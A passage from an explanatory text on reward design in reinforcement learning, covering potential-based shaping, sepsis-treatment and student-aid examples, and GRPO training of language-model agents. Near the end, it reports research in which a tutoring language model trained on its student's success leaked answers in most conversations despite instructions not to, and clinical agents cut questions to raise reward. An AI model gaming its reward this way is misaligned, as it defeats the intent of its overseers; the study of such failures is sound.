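Even a perfect evaluation measures only the outcome defined by its reward. Both student-aid estimates measure discounted graduations. If the policy raised graduation by steering students into easy courses, both would count this purely as an improvement, and a more accurate estimator would do so more reliably. Zhao recommends changing the definition of the outcome during stress testing because a policy can exploit whatever the reward leaves out.

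Policies trained on different rewards are also hard to compare. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that off-policy evaluation usually assumes one fixed reward, so it cannot fairly rank policies trained to maximise different ones. The study instead measures how far doctors departed from each policy's advice and relates this to several results, including how quickly patients recovered from shock and how much drug and fluid they received. This takes account of results that a reward for survival omits. However, doctors may depart from the advice most often with the patients who are hardest to treat, so a link between disagreement and poor results does not prove that following the advice would have helped.

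A university could evaluate the same graduation policy on several measures. Cost would be the easiest, because the records show which aid each student received and the finance office knows roughly what it cost. Learning would be harder to measure, because the records reflect it mainly through grades, which a policy could also raise by steering students into easy courses.

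## Adding rewards before the end

A university that measures cost or grades every term could base a reward on them each term instead of waiting for graduation. A reward given before the end of an episode is called an intermediate reward. Some designers add one to help a program learn the same goal faster. Others add one to change the goal, for example by subtracting the cost of aid from the reward. The formula looks much the same in both cases, so a designer who only wants to speed up learning can change the goal by accident.

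### The case for rewarding only the end

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warn in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* that an agent rewarded for subgoals may achieve them without achieving the final goal. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture many and still lose the game. They argue that designers should use the reward to specify what the program is to achieve, and put their ideas about how to achieve it elsewhere.

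Anyone who rewards a subgoal has to know how much it contributes to the goal in every situation. Suppose a university gave a reward of 0.1 for each course passed as well as 1 for graduation. Helping a student pass four easy optional courses this term would earn 0.4, while helping her pass two hard compulsory courses would earn 0.2 plus any increase in her chance of graduating. Ignoring later terms, the reward favours the optional courses unless the compulsory ones raise that chance by more than 20 percentage points.

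*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a well-known failure of this kind from a 1998 experiment. Randløv and Alstrøm gave a program learning to ride a bicycle extra reward for progress towards a destination. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly without arriving.

### The case for earlier rewards

A terminal reward delays the learner's feedback. Bahrpeyma describes Laud and DeJong's measure of this delay, the "reward horizon", which is the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. In the student-aid records, the horizon is nearly ten for a first-term decision. A reward for each term's results would cut it to one.

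Early results can also be less noisy. Detecting a rise in graduation from 60% to 65% takes almost 1,500 students in each group, because so much else happens to a student before the end of a degree. If the same aid raised the share who pass all their courses next term from 60% to 75%, about 150 students per group would be enough. But the smaller experiment would show only that the aid helped for a term, and the university would still have to assume that the benefit lasts.

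Intermediate rewards are also often recommended because they guide exploration. A robot rewarded only after it has grasped an object and put it on a shelf may never complete the whole sequence by chance, so a small reward for touching the object helps it learn the first step. This reason doesn't apply to offline learning, where the program cannot explore and the records already contain the successful cases.

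### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. When the program moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

A move to a more promising state usually earns something, and a move to a less promising one costs something. This is potential-based shaping.

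To see its effect on a whole episode, take the states $s_1,\dots,s_T$ and call the final situation, such as having graduated or left, $s_{T+1}$. The discounted sum of the added rewards begins

$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr]+\gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\bigr]+\gamma^2\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_4)-\Phi(s_3)\bigr]+\dots$$

The program gains $\gamma\Phi(s_2)$ when it arrives in the second state and loses exactly the same amount when it leaves. The same happens with every later state, so the sum collapses like a telescope to

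$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1).$$

If the potential is zero once the episode is over, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. The starting state is set before the policy acts, so this term changes every policy's value from that state by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The optimal action value changes from $Q^*(s,a)$ to $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. This subtracts the same $\Phi(s)$ from all ten aid actions in a state, so the best action does not change.

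In this example, γ is 1 and the potential is a student's predicted chance of graduating. Each added reward is the next prediction minus the current one, and the prediction is set to zero after the student graduates or leaves.

| Term | Graduate: predicted chance | Graduate: added reward | Dropout: predicted chance | Dropout: added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
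| 3 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3, on leaving |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.8, on graduating | | |
| Total | | −0.5 | | −0.5 |

Including the reward of 1 for graduation, the two returns are 0.5 and −0.5. They still differ by 1, although the program received some feedback in every term.

A policy also can't raise its total by going round in circles under such a reward. Some steps around a loop may earn a positive amount, but the other steps cancel it. Bahrpeyma adds that, by the converse of Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, no other added reward that depends only on the transition is safe in every environment, apart from a rescaling of the original reward. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer needs to know something about that environment to be sure.

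The ideal potential is the value of the state under the best policy. The expected reward for an action, including the added part, is then the action's value minus the value of the best action. If the best aid gives a student a 65% chance of graduating and another kind gives 60%, the program receives on average 0 for the first and −0.05 for the second in the same term, so it no longer needs to look ahead. A designer who knew these values would not need a learning program, so in practice the potential is a guess.

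A bad guess slows learning but doesn't change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma cites a result by Wiewiora that explains why. If a basic Q-learning program keeps its estimates in a table and chooses actions by comparing their values within a state, shaping has the same effect on its choices as starting the table at $\Phi$ instead of zero. These starting values matter less as training continues.

This limits what shaping could do for the student-aid system. Its training took 38 seconds, so it does not need to be faster, and a potential estimated from the same 1,342 students would add no new evidence about who graduates. If staff had given study plans mainly to students in trouble, the potential's predictions would reflect that too.

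### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem does not cover episodes that end with a nonzero potential. Suppose the potential is the share of a degree's courses that a student has completed, and the university forgets to set it to zero when the student leaves. At γ = 1, a graduate earns 2 in total, and a student who drops out after nearly all of the courses earns almost 1.

| Plan | Graduate | Courses completed by those who leave | Return with potential kept at the end | Return with potential set to zero |
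|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| B | 55% | 80% | 1.46 | 0.55 |

Keeping the potential at the end makes plan B look better, although fewer of its students graduate. The university might want to give credit for courses completed by students who leave, since some can transfer them. In that case, it should include this value explicitly in the reward, with a weight it has chosen. The potential at the end only has to be the same whatever the policy did, but zero is the usual choice. Bahrpeyma warns that a program that learns its own potential may not learn to make it zero at the end, so the designer has to set it to zero.

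The discount factor in the added reward must also match the one used in training. Many designers reward the plain change, $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, while training with γ below 1. This equals the safe formula, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, plus $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$, a small reward for being in a promising state. At γ = 0.99, a student with a predicted chance of 0.7 adds an extra 0.007 each term, or about 0.07 over ten terms. That is small compared with the reward for a degree, but it rewards keeping students enrolled whether or not they graduate.

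Potentials also change over time, for example when a university updates its prediction model every year. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to this case. It requires the program to subtract, on leaving a state, the same potential it used on arriving there. If a program stores old transitions and later recalculates only one of the two potentials in each added reward, the added rewards no longer cancel.

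Even when the designer gets all of this right, the guarantee is about the best policy, which a neural network trained for a limited time may not find. Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to every potential improved deep reinforcement learning, though in theory this should not change the best policy. Bahrpeyma takes this as a sign that the theorem alone cannot predict how a network will learn.

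### Adding a risk score directly

Universities and hospitals often already have a risk score, and the easiest way to use it is to add it to the reward unchanged. Suppose a university adds each student's predicted chance of graduating to the reward every term, with γ = 1. A student who graduates after eight terms with an average prediction of 0.7 receives 5.6 from the predictions and 1 for the degree, for a total of 6.6. A student who stays for fourteen terms with an average prediction of 0.5 and then drops out receives 7. The dropout's total is higher even if the score predicts graduation well, because every term in which graduation seems possible adds to the reward.

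Rewarding only improvements creates the same problem as in the bicycle example. Suppose a rise in the predicted chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 earns 0.3 and a fall is not penalised. A student who slips back to 0.4 and recovers three times then earns the policy 0.9, so the policy could collect reward by repeatedly withdrawing help and restoring it. Subtracting 0.3 for each fall from 0.7 to 0.4 removes this gain.

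A risk score is also vulnerable to causal Goodhart. If attendance predicts graduation only because motivated students attend, making attendance compulsory raises the score without making anyone more likely to graduate. Potential-based shaping protects against this too, because any reward the policy gains from a misleading rise in the score is subtracted by the end.

### Three rewards for the same sepsis patients

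Sepsis researchers have used several rewards for the same medical task. *Position*, the critical paper in which random policies sometimes beat trained ones, compares three of them. All three use four-hour steps and the same choice of fluid and vasopressor doses.

The outcome reward is the same as the AI Clinician's, except that it is based on death in hospital rather than death within 90 days. It is given by $r_t=\mathbf 1[t=T]\,r_{\text{end}}$, where $r_{\text{end}}$ is 100 for survival and −100 for death.

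Another reward uses the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and the level of lactate in the blood, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. If $\kappa_t$ is the SOFA score and $v_t$ the lactate level, it is

$$r_t=-0.025\,\mathbf 1[\kappa_{t+1}=\kappa_t>0]-0.125(\kappa_{t+1}-\kappa_t)-2\tanh(v_{t+1}-v_t)+\mathbf 1[t=T]\,r_{\text{end}},$$

where $r_{\text{end}}$ is 15 for survival and −15 for death. The function tanh flattens large changes, so no single rise in lactate can cost more than 2 points. The small first term is a penalty for organ failure that stays the same.

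The last reward uses NEWS2, an early-warning score that hospitals calculate from vital signs. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and written $n_t$, it gives

$$r_t=-n_t+\mathbf 1[t=T]\,r_{\text{end}},$$

where $r_{\text{end}}$ is −1 for death and 0 for survival.

Two hypothetical patients show how much these rewards differ. One survives and has a full 72-hour record, or 18 steps, with an average warning score of 0.3. Her SOFA score falls by 1 in four of the steps, and her lactate falls by 1 in two of them. The other dies after three steps with a warning score of 0.9 throughout, and his SOFA score and lactate each rise by 2 at every step. With γ at 1, their returns are as follows.

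| Reward | Survivor | Patient who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | +100 | −100 |
| SOFA and lactate | +18.2 | −21.5 |
| NEWS2 | −5.4 | −3.7 |

Under the NEWS2 reward, the patient who dies scores higher, because the survivor is penalised for 18 steps of moderate illness and the other patient for only three steps of severe illness. The earlier university example has the same fault, since subtracting 0.1 for each term makes an early dropout score higher than a slow graduate. The NEWS2 penalties also seem large enough to matter in the real data, where the doctors' average return under this reward was −4.39 and death can account for at most 1 point of that. A potential-based version would instead give a reward of $n_t-\gamma n_{t+1}$ at each step and count the NEWS2 score as zero at the end.

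The SOFA and lactate reward comes closer to safe shaping. Its SOFA term rewards changes in the score, so with γ at 1 the term's total depends only on the first and last scores. A fall from 10 to 4 adds 0.75 points. Survival and death are 30 points apart, so this fall adds the same expected reward as a 2.5-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival.

The lactate term does not cancel in the same way, because tanh compresses large changes more than small ones. If lactate jumps by 4 in one step, the program loses 2 points. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, the program gains 6.1. Lactate is back at its starting level, but the program has a net gain of 4.1 points, equivalent to an increase of almost 14 percentage points in the probability of survival. Doctors cannot control lactate this precisely, and there is no evidence that any trained policy learned to exploit the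 effect. But the formula unintentionally rewards sudden deterioration followed by slow recovery more than a steady level.

### How the reward changes which program wins

*Position* also reports which learning methods did best under each reward. It compares ten policies: four from reinforcement learning, one that imitated doctors, and five naive rules such as giving no drugs. Each was tested on nine measures, 13 groups of patients and three rewards, with five repetitions, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. A policy scored a "win" when it came first on a measure for a given patient group and reward.

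On the full test set, a deep Q-network won most often under the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning, one of the pessimistic algorithms, won most often under the outcome reward. Under the SOFA and lactate reward, plain imitation won more often than every reinforcement learning policy. Two research groups studying the same patients could therefore have drawn firm but different conclusions about the best algorithm if each had tried only one of these rewards.

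Wins are a rough guide because four of the nine measures score how closely a policy matches the doctors' own choices, which favours imitation, and the other five estimate returns by methods that the paper itself finds unreliable. For example, the deep Q-network succeeded under NEWS2 even though its agreement with doctors was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for imitation. It seems far more likely that the network learned to score well on a strange reward with an unreliable evaluation than that it found a much better way to treat sepsis.

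The paper does find one advantage in frequent rewards, which can make a policy's value easier to estimate. Under the outcome reward and the SOFA and lactate reward, the largest errors in estimated value occurred mostly in patients with high estimates, apparently because the estimator failed to capture the large final reward. The errors showed no such pattern under the smoother NEWS2 reward, but much of what that reward measures is time spent ill rather than survival.

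In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) tested for this sensitivity to the reward. They trained policies to choose ventilator settings for Covid-19 patients, using records of 1,118 admissions to Dutch intensive care units. The intermediate rewards were based on how well the lungs exchanged gases, and the final reward combined death, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. Because nobody knew how to weigh the intermediate rewards against the final one, they trained policies with six different weightings, then evaluated each policy under the five it had not been trained on.

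Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well under the initial weighting, but 44% of those no longer did when the weighting changed. A hospital could choose from the about 9,600 that still performed well without first agreeing on the weights.

Passing this test offers only limited reassurance, because all six weightings use the same measures. Roggeveen and colleagues used length of stay as a stand-in for quality of life because they had too little information about patients after discharge. If a shorter stay sometimes means that doctors sent a patient home too early, all six weightings have the same flaw. Similarly, a university could test several weightings of courses passed and graduation without learning anything about students who pass without understanding the material.

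### A mortality index and less fluid

In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) changed only the reward, so their results show the effect of an intermediate reward more directly. They used 21,189 intensive care stays, divided into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm sorted the patients' conditions into 200 states, and the program chose among 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose.

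Liu and colleagues' program shows doctors a range of acceptable treatments instead of recommending a single dose. They retrained it on 100 resampled versions of the data to see how much each estimated value varied. The program rules out any action that is worse than its top-ranked action at 99% confidence and keeps the rest. It also marks actions that no doctor had taken in that state.

With a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death, the program rejected 69.9% of the doctors' actions. Liu and colleagues then added an intermediate reward based on a mortality index, a model's prediction of the patient's risk of death. The program received a reward equal to any fall in predicted risk over four hours, and a penalty equal to any rise. The share of rejected actions fell to 64.0%, and the average recommended fluid fell by 13.6%, from 485 to 419 ml per four hours.

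The largest change was that the program recommended less fluid for patients who did not currently meet the definition of sepsis. With the terminal reward alone, it had also recommended the largest fluid volumes for septic shock more often than doctors gave them, and adding the index made those recommendations less common. Recommended vasopressor use in sepsis and septic shock fell overall, though high doses became slightly more common for sepsis without shock.

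Liu and colleagues suggest that the new reward is closer to what doctors aim for, because doctors try to stabilise a patient over the next few hours as well as save the patient's life. This is a reasonable explanation for the closer agreement. But agreement with doctors doesn't prove that the treatment is better, and even after the change the program rejected nearly two-thirds of their decisions. Intensive care doctors are unlikely to be wrong that often. Liu and colleagues point out that a doctor who knows more about the patient than the program may get better results, even if the program gives the doctor's policy a lower value.

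The index predicts death fairly well overall. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died 85% of the time, more often than the SOFA score does. But at the cut-off Liu and colleagues report, only about a third of the patients it flags as likely to die actually do.

The added reward is nearly potential-based, with the negative of the predicted risk as the potential, but the final step is missing. When a patient dies or goes home, the program receives only the +1 or −1. If $z_1$ is the first predicted risk and $z_T$ the last one before the end, the undiscounted return is

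$$\pm1+z_1-z_T .$$

The policy can influence the last prediction but not the first. The rewards for survival and death differ by 2 points, so lowering the last predicted risk by 0.2 raises the average return as much as saving ten more patients in every hundred. Adding $z_T$ back at the final step would have removed this effect.

If the added rewards had come from a true potential defined on the program's 200 states, they could have changed the recommendations only where actions were tied or training was incomplete. The fall in recommended fluid therefore probably came from a shift in the goal, or from differences in risk between patients in the same cluster.

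Liu and colleagues also found that their method was biased against aggressive treatment. They attribute this to confounding, as in the study-plan example: when very sick and healthier patients share a state, the program learns to treat everyone in it less. To reduce the bias, they weighted the features most closely related to treatment and survival more heavily before forming the clusters. Patients within a state then resembled each other more, though some mixing remained.

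An intermediate reward does not protect against this bias. If healthier patients get less fluid and their predicted risk also falls faster, a reward based on the index will wrongly credit the smaller doses every four hours. The drop from 485 to 419 ml may be appropriate, since too much fluid harms patients, or it may result from the same bias, and it is not possible to tell which from these records.

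### Learning the reward from discharge summaries

If nobody can write down the right weights, a program might infer them from people's judgements of whole cases. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* draws such judgements from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. A language model read each summary and rated the stay from 1, a rapid and possibly avoidable death, to 5, survival with a good recovery. Three clinicians rated 150 of the summaries, and the model's ratings matched theirs about as well as theirs matched each other's.

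The ratings then became comparisons. If stay $i$ has a higher rating than stay $j$, the learned reward should give it a higher total. With $R(i)$ for the sum of the rewards over all the steps of stay $i$, the chance that stay $i$ is the better one is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{R(i)}}{e^{R(i)}+e^{R(j)}}.$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the formula gives 73%. Training adjusts a neural network, which assigns a reward to each combination of condition and dose, until the formula fits the comparisons. Pairs with a wide gap in ratings count for more, as do summaries with more information about sepsis treatment.

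On the main dataset of 25,370 stays, the learned reward tracked recovery better than a reward for survival alone. Its correlation with days free of organ support in the first week was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for the survival reward. The survival reward tracked death more closely. Doctors' departures from the policies trained on each reward were about equally associated with death, but departures from the learned-reward policy were more strongly associated with slow recovery and heavy use of drugs and fluid. The results were similar but weaker among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. When the researchers shuffled the ratings among patients, the correlations nearly vanished.

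These are associations, and the one between dose and reward needs particularly careful interpretation. The learned reward takes the dose as an input, and in less severely ill patients it falls as the dose rises. Lower doses may be better for them, but patients who did badly also tended to receive more treatment, so the network could have learned to rate high doses poorly for the same reason that Liu and colleagues' program did.

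A rating for a whole stay also doesn't show which hours went well. The network has to divide it among up to 18 steps, and many divisions would fit the ratings equally well. The researchers show that frequent rewards are not enough by themselves, since the NEWS2 reward is just as frequent and did worse. They did not test the simplest alternative, giving the 1-to-5 rating once, at the end. That would still be a terminal reward, but it would distinguish a good recovery from bare survival. A university could likewise grade each finished case, and the physics student who became a nurse might receive a 4.

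### Step costs in academic advising

In Academic Advising, a planning benchmark derived from a 2014 competition, a simulated student chooses courses each semester until the degree is complete. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) used versions with 10 to 30 courses and a limit of one or two courses per semester. The student loses 1 point for taking a course, 2 for retaking one, and another 5 for every semester without a finished degree. Graduation earns no points, but it stops the penalties.

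Tolpin ran two planning methods 25 times each. In the first three versions, both reliably found policies with a reasonable chance of finishing the degree. In the harder versions, the results either varied greatly from run to run or settled on a policy close to a random walk, which kept the cost of each semester low but never completed the degree.

A policy may idle because it has failed to learn or because idling scores better under the reward as written, and these problems call for different remedies. Suppose a degree has 20 courses, the student takes one per semester, and each attempt succeeds half the time. Finishing takes about 40 semesters on average and loses the student about 260 points: 200 for the semesters, 20 for first attempts and 40 for retakes. A student who never enrols loses 5 points per semester until the simulation stops. If it stops after 100 semesters, idling loses 500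 points, so studying is clearly better and a policy that idles has failed to learn. If it stops after 40, idling loses only 200 points and is the better choice.

Shaping would help with the failure to learn. A student will lose about 13 points on average for each remaining course, so the designer could set the potential at −13 for every course still to pass, which is zero at graduation without any adjustment. Passing a course would then immediately earn 13 points. An average semester of study would total about 0 and an idle one −5, and the program could detect this difference immediately. Tolpin gave the methods no such guidance, and both also keep some randomness in their choices by design, so the results are better evidence of how hard it is to find a long sequence of good choices than of how step costs work in general.

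If the simulation stops after 40 semesters, the same potential does not make studying the better choice. The potential has to be zero at the cut-off as well as at graduation, so an idle student gets back 13 points for each of the 20 courses never passed, and idling still scores about 60 points more than studying. To reverse this, the designer would have to change the goal itself, for example by subtracting at least 60 more points for reaching the cut-off without a degree. The penalty would have to be larger still if many students who study also run out of time.

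## Language-model agents trained only on the final result

Developers also use terminal rewards to train language-model agents, which act over several steps, for example by asking about a patient's symptoms before recommending treatment. Under outcome-only training, an agent's reward depends only on its final answer or result. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) describes this as the dominant method for training agents that gather information before acting, such as search and coding assistants. Unlike the student-aid program, these agents can make thousands of new attempts at tasks that a computer scores immediately, so a shortage of final results is less of a problem.

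### How one score reaches every token

A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One round works as follows:

1. The model makes several complete attempts at the same task, often eight.
2. A program scores each final result, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
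4. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage, and lowers the probability of every token in attempts with a negative one.

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that task.

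Suppose a model investigating chest pain asks for a heart tracing, asks for the same tracing again, asks about a rash, and then chooses the right treatment. Of the three questions, only the first helped, but the tokens in all four steps get the same advantage of 1.73. In an attempt that fails, a sensible request for the tracing gets the same −0.58 as every other step. This is the simpler method from the example of Ana and Bruno, which gives every action the final result of its own record.

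Over many attempts, much of this error cancels out. A useless question should appear about equally often in successes and failures, while a useful one should appear more often in successes. But this requires enough attempts of both kinds, which are harder to get when tasks are long. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, trained small networks to reverse a binary sequence, with a reward only if the whole sequence was right. GRPO's error rate was 10–15% for sequences of seven symbols and about 50% for sequences of ten. A random guess has a 1 in 128 chance of being right for seven symbols and 1 in 1,024 for ten, so at first most groups of eight attempts contain no successes.

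The algorithm also matters. Kaddour's alternative calculates how probable each attempt in the group should become, then fits the model to those probabilities. With the same terminal reward, its error rate stayed below 20% at every length.

### Three simulated clinical tasks

Murphy and Saenz tested whether outcome-only training teaches a model to gather evidence before it acts. They used MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model, and wrote a simulator for three tasks. In each task, the model can query findings one at a time, and the simulator reports whether each is present or absent. The episode ends when the model chooses an action.

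| Task | Decision | Findings it can ask about | Possible actions | High-risk cases among 60 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refill triage | Whether to renew, change or refuse a prescription | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Diagnostics | How urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Titration | How strongly to treat a patient at risk of both clots and bleeding | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The reward is

$$R=U(\mu,a)-0.03\,n,$$

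where $U$ is the value of action $a$ for a patient whose hidden condition is $\mu$, and $n$ is the number of questions. An action worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. Murphy and Saenz chose the values in $U$ by hand.

Murphy and Saenz chose every probability in the simulator, so they could calculate the exact best policy. Before each question, this policy calculates how every possible answer would change the best action, and it stops when no question is worth 0.03. In diagnostics, it asks 3.9 questions on average. Murphy and Saenz sampled 12 attempts per test case and defined "support" as the share of cases in which at least one attempt came within 0.03 of the best policy's reward. Support measures what a model can do on a good attempt, which may be much better than what it usually does.

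They compared outcome-only training with a version that adds credit for questions that reduce uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, $H=-\sum p\ln p$, where the $p$'s are the probabilities of the patient's possible conditions. The training reward becomes

$$R_{\text{train}}=U(\mu,a)-0.03\,n+\lambda\sum_t\,(H_{t-1}-H_t).$$

If two conditions are equally likely, $H$ is 0.69. If an answer makes one of them 90% likely, $H$ falls to 0.33. With λ at 0.2, that question earns a credit of about 0.07, more than twice the 0.03 penalty for asking it. A repeated question earns no credit but still incurs the penalty. The test scores exclude this credit, so a model cannot raise them just by collecting it.

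Although the method is called credit assignment, it adds the credits into one total for the whole dialogue, and GRPO still gives every token in the dialogue the same advantage. The credits change which dialogues beat the group average but do not identify the useful question within a dialogue. Their sum equals the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end. This would be potential-based shaping if the last term were cancelled when the episode ends. Because it is not cancelled, the credit rewards certainty for its own sake, which changes the goal. Murphy and Saenz accordingly do not claim that the credit leaves the best policy unchanged.

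### Higher average reward with fewer questions

These are the diagnostics results. The figures for outcome-only training and for question credit are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Average reward | Questions | Support, 35 moderate cases | Reward, 2 high-risk cases | Support, 2 high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.251 | 2.5 | 26% | 0.160 | 50% |
| Outcome-only | 0.285 | 1.8 | 38% | 0.098 | 33% |
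| With question credit | 0.313 | 2.1 | 67% | 0.157 | 50% |

Outcome-only training raised the average reward, but the model asked fewer questions and did worse on the high-risk cases. For one high-risk patient with abdominal pain, the best policy asks four questions and then orders emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. An outcome-only model most often asked one question and admitted the patient, which earned 0.17.

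Murphy and Saenz describe such behaviour as exploiting the reward. In this task, however, the best policy maximises the same reward and asks roughly four questions, so the reward as written does not favour stopping after one, and the failure is in what the model learned. One likely reason is that high-risk cases are rare. Their reward fell by 0.062, but they make up only 2 of the 60 test cases, so this lowered the average by about 0.002. The savings and improvements on other cases easily outweighed that loss.

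The best evidence for question credit is that support on the 35 moderate cases rose from 38% to 67%. The gain in average reward is modest, and the two methods' ranges across runs overlap. The models trained with question credit still asked only about half as many questions as the best policy.

The high-risk figures are very weak evidence because the diagnostics test set contains only two high-risk cases. Every 50% in the table refers to the same abdominal case, and the 33% arises because one of the three outcome-only runs failed on that case. Murphy and Saenz call the difference only suggestive.

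### When credit for questions led to too many

Murphy and Saenz also tried separating questions from decisions. In one phase, the model could only gather findings and was rewarded for making the patient's condition identifiable. In the other, it chose an action from those findings and was rewarded for the action's value. At its best checkpoint, a saved version from partway through training, the model succeeded on both high-risk diagnostics cases and had an average reward of 0.329. But it asked 4.4 questions on average, and support on low-risk cases fell from 48% to 4% because it kept investigating patients who needed no more tests. By the end of training, it asked 5.0 questions on average, and its high-risk support had fallen back to 50%. Murphy and Saenz also chose the best checkpoint by its results on the test cases, so those results overstate how well it would do on new cases.

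In titration, the number of questions depended heavily on λ. The best policy there asks about 2.8.

| λ | Questions | Dialogues with one question | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 |
| 0 (outcome-only) | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 |

A useful question in this task lowers the entropy by about 0.33. At λ = 0.03, this adds 0.01 to the reward, which is less than the penalty for asking. At λ = 0.1 it adds 0.033, just enough to offset the penalty. At λ = 0.2 it adds 0.066, so asking increases the model's total reward even when the answer will not change the treatment.

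Murphy and Saenz consider 0.1 the best calibrated setting because its average number of questions is close to that of the best policy. But 62% of those dialogues still contained a single question, so the others must have averaged more than five. The models that asked least also had a higher average reward. Questions add little in this task, where even the best policy beats the best fixed treatment by only 0.075. The objection to the one-question models is that they treat aggressively without checking the risks, which the reward accounts for only through the effect on the result.

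In refill triage, training began from a model that had learned to imitate good example dialogues. This starting model asked 2.8 questions and scored 0.195 on the high-risk cases. Outcome-only training raised its average reward from 0.318 to 0.431, but cut its questions to 1.3 and its high-risk score to 0.032. With question credit, the model did little better, asking 1.6 questions and scoring 0.043 on the high-risk cases.

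Murphy and Saenz ran a further experiment with a larger test set, in which 14 of the 200 cases were high-risk. They first trained a diagnostics model on examples from which they had removed 70% of the high-risk ones. The model usually did badly on high-risk patients, but in each of the 14 cases at least one of its 12 attempts was good. After further training with question credit, there was a good attempt in only two of the 14 cases, and with separate phases in five. But the average high-risk reward rose from −0.285 to 0.092 with question credit and 0.040 with separate phases, so the models made fewer terrible decisions without learning the right procedure. When the examples contained no high-risk patients, the model never chose emergency treatment, so GRPO had no successful attempt to reinforce.

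These results all come from one small model and simulated patients whose answers are always clear and correct. Only the main diagnostics comparison had more than one training run. No clinical experts checked the values of the actions. Calculating the credit also requires the exact probability of each condition after every answer, which a hospital would have to estimate.

### A tutor that gives away the answer

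A terminal reward can also fail because the model learns to do exactly what is rewarded. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to tutor mathematics, with a second language model acting as the student. After a conversation of up to 16 turns, the student model tried the problem several times. The tutor's reward was the share of these attempts that were correct, and GRPO applied it equally to everything the tutor had written.

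This reward is for the student model's success after the lesson, and the tutor can earn it without teaching. The student model answers with the whole conversation in view, so the easiest way to make it succeed is to tell it the answer. When the tutor was trained on this reward alone, the student's success rate on 500 test problems rose by 36.2 percentage points between the start and end of the conversation. The tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, compared with 29.3% before training. It did so even when instructed not to, sometimes by reducing a problem to a question like "2+3=?".

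Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues then added a term for teaching quality. Language-model judges checked each conversation for leaked answers and unhelpful teaching, and if any judge rejected it, the tutor lost λ points. The teaching score in the table comes from a model not used in training.

| Penalty λ | Rise in student's success (points) | Conversations that leaked the solution | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
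| Untrained tutor | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

Tutors that leaked less generally produced a smaller rise in success. But a penalty of 1.25 did better than 1.0 in every column, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. A tutor trained on the judges' verdicts alone leaked in only 3.4% of conversations, but the student's success rose by just 7.6 points.

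At a penalty of 0.5, a tutor that gives away the answer can earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so leaking can be the better strategy whenever honest teaching would succeed less than half the time. At a penalty of 1 or more, a rejected conversation earns at most 0, the minimum for an accepted one. The remaining leaks must come from incomplete learning or from conversations that the training judges accepted but a different judge rejected in testing.

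The judges' verdict also comes only at the end, so this reward is still terminal. The improvement came from rewarding something the first version had left out. Neither version measures lasting learning, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say should be tested after a delay, on similar problems. They used a single student model and no real students. A real student might remember a well-explained answer, or learn nothing from a conversation that the judges liked.

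### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

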